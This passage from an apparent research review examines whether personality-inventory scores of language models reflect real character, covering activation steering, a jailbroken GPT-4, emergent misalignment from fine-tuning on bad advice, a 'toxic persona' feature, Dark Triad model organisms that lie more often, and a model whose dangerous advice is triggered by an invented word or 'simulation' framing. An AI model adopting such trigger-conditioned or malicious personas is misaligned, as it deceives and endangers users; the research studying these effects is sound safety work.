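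Steering in either direction shows what *can* move a score. To find out what post-training *did* move, the researcher can reset one direction at a time. Let $\hat v$ be a direction of length 1 and $m$ the base model's average position along it on the same item. In the post-trained model, the researcher replaces the current position with $m$:

$$h\leftarrow h-(\langle h,\hat v\rangle-m)\,\hat v$$

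If the inventory score was $S_0$ before post-training and $S_1$ after it, and the reset brings it to $S_r$, the share of the change that depends on this direction is

$$E=\frac{S_1-S_r}{S_1-S_0}$$

Suppose agreeableness rose from 3.2 to 4.2, and the share of considerate choices in ordinary tasks rose from 40% to 60%. If resetting the trait direction brings them to 3.5 and 46%, $E$ is 0.7 for both, and the character reading has strong support. If resetting the assessment direction brings the score to 3.5 and leaves the choices at 60%, post-training mostly taught the model to answer personality tests well. The shares for the four directions need not add up to 1, because the directions can overlap. Kocielnik and colleagues handled this by subtracting one set of directions from another before steering, and the same step would work here.

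The base model's positions must also be comparable with the post-trained model's. This is plausible because directions transferred well in OLMo and Gemma, but the researcher would need to check it for each pair. Following Martorell and Bianchi, the researcher should record the activations both before the item appears and just before the answer.

Kocielnik and colleagues have done much of the steering, but only for one trait and not in base models. Lu and colleagues have steered base models along the assistant direction, but measured the effect through free-form self-descriptions. Combining the two designs would require open-weight models, which already exist.

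### Limits of evidence from activations

A researcher may be able to read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which Big Five trait an inventory item concerns, and they worked from about a fifth of the way through the network onward. Forcing the relevant neurons to extreme values changed the classifier's answer up to about 80% of the time, but changed the trait label the model wrote only up to about 50% of the time. The model was asked to sort the items, not to rate itself, and all three readings are compatible with a model that can identify which trait an item is about.

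The Big Five traits are also hard to steer one at a time. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Frising and Balcells, who found that directions for these traits worked well for reading them but less well for steering, and Bhandari and colleagues, who found that the directions depended on one another. Steering a model toward agreeableness may therefore also make it more conscientious, even if post-training did not link the two traits.

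Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the direction may be wrong or the steering too weak. Stronger steering can break the model. When Berg and Lulla raised the number of steered features from three to five, the model gave no usable answer to 9 of the 12 scenarios. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found specific style cues much easier to steer than whole identities. The 0 out of 40 result in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence about the directions they tried, but it doesn't rule out a risk-taking direction that nobody has found.

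These methods are biased towards finding what the model learned in pre-training. Researchers start from roles and traits with familiar names, prompt the model to act them out, and have a judge confirm that it did. This will find roles such as consultant and ghost, and traits such as cruelty, which are all common in pre-training text. It is less likely to find something that post-training added and that resembles no human character, such as a habit of favouring answers that scored well. Lu and colleagues think the Assistant gained some associations during post-training, including that of being an AI. To find other additions, researchers could look for directions that steer a post-trained model but have no effect in its base version.

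## Testing the model away from its default character

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered the inventory as the assistant. Researchers can also give it the same inventory after removing this default character, either by getting past the model's safeguards or by training it further. The new scores are often darker, with less agreeableness and more willingness to manipulate people. The prompt or training that removes the default character may also supply another one. If so, the darker scores describe the replacement rather than a real character that post-training had covered up.

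### GPT-4 with its safeguards bypassed

In an early example, *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues gave 13 questionnaires to several models, including GPT-4 in its normal state and with its safeguards bypassed. They ran each questionnaire ten times with the items shuffled. They hoped the bypass would bring out GPT-4's "true thoughts". GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but newer models raise the same problem of interpretation.

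| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-4, safeguards bypassed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Conscientiousness (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Openness (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Extraversion (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Neuroticism (1 to 5) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Narcissism (1 to 9) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 9) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 9) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
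| Lie scale (0 to 21) | 18.0 | 17.5 | about 7 |

Huang and colleagues say that the bypass made GPT-4 more like people. This is true of most traits, but its psychopathy score rose from well below the human average to far above it.

The lie scale is the best check on whether the bypass removed a habit of self-flattery. Psychologists use it to detect people who describe themselves too favourably, with questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" If the bypass had removed such a habit, the score should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only half a point. The bypassed model scored far higher than people do on psychopathy, yet its answers still described almost faultless habits. Those answers might be true of a language model, which has few chances to commit everyday human failings, but in that case the high lie score was never a sign of self-flattery.

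The bypass may also have made GPT-4 worse at answering. Seven of the eight trait scores moved toward the middle of their scales, and the range of GPT-4's ratings of eight fields of work narrowed from 2.9–4.1 to 3.2–3.5. If half of the bypassed model's answers were random, agreeableness would fall from 4.8 to 3.9, conscientiousness would fall from 4.7 to 3.85, and neuroticism would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. The actual scores were almost exactly these.

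Random answers can't explain everything, because they would have raised psychopathy only to 3.1, and it rose to 4.7. They would also have lowered the lie score to about 14, but that score varied too much between runs for ten runs to rule out random answering. The bypassed profile is probably part real change and part confusion, and the Big Five part could be mostly confusion.

### What a model without safety training is like

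A better way to look for a hidden character is to leave out the safety training without adding anything sinister. OpenAI has made such models for internal use. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its post-training left out examples of refusing harmful requests and rewarded the model for answering every query. They gave it 44 prompts that might draw out malicious or unethical replies, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world.

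The helpful-only model gave such replies 7% of the time. These came from a few narrow problems, including dangerous replies to a vulnerable user, and the model was not generally malicious. If safety training had been hiding a generally malicious character, it should have appeared here. But the model had gone through other post-training, so it may have had an assistant character of its own, and the result doesn't show what the base model is like.

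Wang and colleagues made the same model broadly malicious by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 requests for advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, paired with incorrect replies. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training GPT-4o on insecure computer code.

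The ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o became malicious to a similar degree after the same fine-tuning. So in these experiments, safety training did not hide a malicious character and did little to prevent one. After reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, became more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

### The toxic persona feature

To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pre-training text. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active on the 44 prompts, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious replies.

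The strongest feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such replies. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones the researchers examined.

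Their explanation is that bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character. Training can therefore easily make bad advice more probable by strengthening that character, which also makes the character's other habits more probable. Marks and colleagues propose that training produces the assistant by the same process, but by strengthening a helpful character.

More recent work on four open-weight models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakens features related to the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million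 web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

The darker model thus resembles a stock character from the pre-training text. The model could already play this character before post-training, but it could also play the nurses, economists and ghosts, and that doesn't make any of them its real self.

The training data affected which bad character the fine-tuned models took on. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies than those trained on subtle errors. The toxic persona feature was still active in all of them.

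The change was also easy to reverse. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious replies to 0.1%, although some other misbehaviour did not fully return to its original level.

These experiments are relevant to inventory scores because the 44 prompts include questions about the model's opinions as well as requests for advice. One feature can therefore influence both what a model says about itself and how it treats a user, as the character reading requires. But Wang and colleagues combined these prompts into a single score and did not measure the Big Five, so their results don't show how closely inventory scores would follow the change in behavior.

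### Training a dark profile with questionnaire answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, did measure traits. They fine-tuned seven post-trained models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers to personality questionnaires. The Machiavellian version learned from 36 statements, each paired with whichever answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", scored higher for Machiavellianism. Other versions learned from 40 statements on narcissism, up to 64 on psychopathy, or all three sets together.

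The researchers then gave every version the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data. The table shows the average scores across the seven models.

| Fine-tuning | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
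| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the training was meant to instil. Machiavellianism was already the models' highest score before the fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that they have a Machiavellian core. The training seems to have produced a generally dark character rather than three distinct ones. Training on narcissistic answers, for instance, raised narcissism scores by 1.04 points, slightly less than it raised scores for Machiavellianism (1.08) or psychopathy (1.20).

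Psychopathy rose the most in all four versions, and Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training had suppressed it the most. A simpler explanation is that it started lowest and had the most room to rise. In the Machiavellian version, psychopathy rose by 60% of the distance between its starting score and the top of the scale, and Machiavellianism rose by 66%.

Training the model in the opposite direction provides a stronger argument against a hidden dark profile. The researchers also made "light" versions by reversing every answer in the training data, and these averaged 1.89 across the three scales, compared with about 2.5 before fine-tuning. If the rise after dark training shows that the assistant was hiding a manipulative character, the fall after light training equally shows that it was hiding an unusually benign one, and both can't be its real profile.

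A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain both results either, because "strongly agree" made up half of the answers in both the dark and the light training data.

The models' choices changed along with their scores. In dilemmas where neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify causing harm, endorsement of the harmful action rose from 22.3% to 44.3% in the version trained on all three traits. Where the harm served a greater good, endorsement rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. Given three chances to gain by deceiving someone, this version lied 1.44 times on average, up from 1.03.

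This is only weak evidence about conduct. The model answered with a number or a choice between two options, which is much closer to filling in a questionnaire than to helping a user. The two increases in harm are also almost equal, which could mean the model had simply become more willing to approve any proposed action. However, the Machiavellian version's approval of unjustifiable harm rose further, to 54.0%. A system prompt also told the models that they were simulating personality profiles and should behave accordingly, which may have helped the traits carry over from the questionnaires to the dilemmas.

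Longer tasks would be a better test, but these models may not be able to do them, because training on such short answers left the models less able to follow instructions.

### One model with two profiles

A single model can also have both a mild profile and a dark one, depending on whether a particular word is in the prompt. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) created such a model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* while looking for a way to confine bad behaviour to a special context. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. They then continued its pre-training on documents in which AI systems misbehave when the word is in their instructions and behave well otherwise.

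After teaching the model to act as an assistant, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the invented word in every system prompt. They then tested it with and without the word on TRAIT, Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

Adding the word raised the model's scores on all three dark traits from low to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness changed little. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the model, trained on replies in different styles such as German or Shakespearean English. Every trait except openness moved in the same direction in all five.

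The word also changed the model's conduct. Without it, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases and misbehaved in 17% of cases on a set of other tests, and both figures rose sharply when the word was present. This experiment supports the character reading most clearly of those in this section, because the same small change to the prompt shifted both the trait scores and the conduct. A habit of using rating scales can't explain the shift in trait scores, because TRAIT doesn't use rating scales.

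However, the link between scores and conduct may be partly a result of the test's format. TRAIT questions look like requests for advice, so a model that has learned to give harmful advice may pick the harmful option without having acquired the rest of a dark personality. An ordinary personality inventory would show whether the model's self-description had changed too.

Some control versions also provide good evidence that the training created the dark profile instead of uncovering it. Their documents said the invented word made an AI relate everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, but these versions misbehaved about as much as the others when the word appeared, apparently because they had gone through the same fine-tuning on dangerous advice with the word in the prompt.

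Such a model would pass an ordinary inventory, so before-and-after scores would not reveal the bad behaviour. Other cues can also bring it out. When O'Brien and colleagues left out the invented word but told the model that it was in "simulation" mode, risky advice rose from 21% to 43%, and "sandbox" mode raised it to 38%. A researcher who introduces the inventory as a simulation might therefore get a different profile from one who gives no introduction, and each profile would be accurate only for its own context.

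### How to tell a new character from the base model's variability

The self-presentation reading assumes only that the model's polished answers hide variability, not a bad character. If that reading is right, removing those answers should make the scores spread out rather than shift together to new values. Testing this requires several different disruptions, many runs of each, and a record of the variance as well as the average.

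Suppose a researcher disrupts a model in four ways and collects agreeableness scores from many separate conversations. Here are two possible sets of results, with invented numbers:

| Disruption | New characters: average | New characters: variance | Base model's spread: average | Base model's spread: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
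| D | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| All conversations | 2.8 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

The bottom row, which pools all the conversations, shows an average of 2.8 and a variance of 0.70 in both cases. A researcher who looked only at that row might conclude that the base model's variability had returned. The variance within each disruption shows whether the model has become unpredictable or has taken on four different but steady characters.

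Published averages can hide the same difference. After Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models to be Machiavellian, the standard deviation of the models' Machiavellianism scores was 0.75, up from 0.29. These figures combine five runs from each of seven models, so each model may have become less consistent, or the training may have affected some models much more than others.

Distinguishing the two readings requires comparing how the model behaves, as well as how it answers, in the same conversations before and after the disruption. The spread of answers is not enough by itself, because a disruption could bring back the base model's range of characters even if post-training had given the model a character.

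| Answers after the disruption | Conduct | Reading that this favours |
|---|---|---|
| A new, steady profile for each disruption | Shifts to match the new profile | Character |
| A new, steady profile for each disruption | Stays as it was | Self-presentation, but without evidence of hidden variability |
| A spread like the base model's | Was already varied and changes little | Self-presentation, including the hidden variability |
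| A spread like the base model's | Was steady and now varies too | Character, since the default character had kept both steady |
| The same preferred number or tendency to agree, even on meaningless statements | No particular relation to the answers | Format |

Every disruption might also lead to the same dark profile, with matching conduct. This would be convincing evidence of a hidden real profile only if the disruptions had nothing dark in common. Lulla and colleagues' four dark versions do resemble one another, but they all learned from dark answers, and the emergently misaligned models all learned to give bad answers.

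The disruptions should therefore include several with no sinister content, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, a long emotional conversation, or steering away from the assistant along the axis that Lu and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues report that after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned replies. The base model's mixture of characters could be starting to return, but this could also be ordinary damage to the model, and incoherent text is hard to judge.

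The researcher could separate damage from a return of the base model's variability by asking the disrupted model to fill in the inventory as a person described in detail in the prompt. If the model can do this accurately, it still understands the items and can use the scale, so a wide spread in its own answers would be stronger evidence that the base model's variability had returned. If it can't, as may have been the case with the bypassed GPT-4, its scores are weak evidence about any character. The base model should answer the same items and do the same tasks, since its spread is the standard for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would be good to extend this way because they started from a base model.
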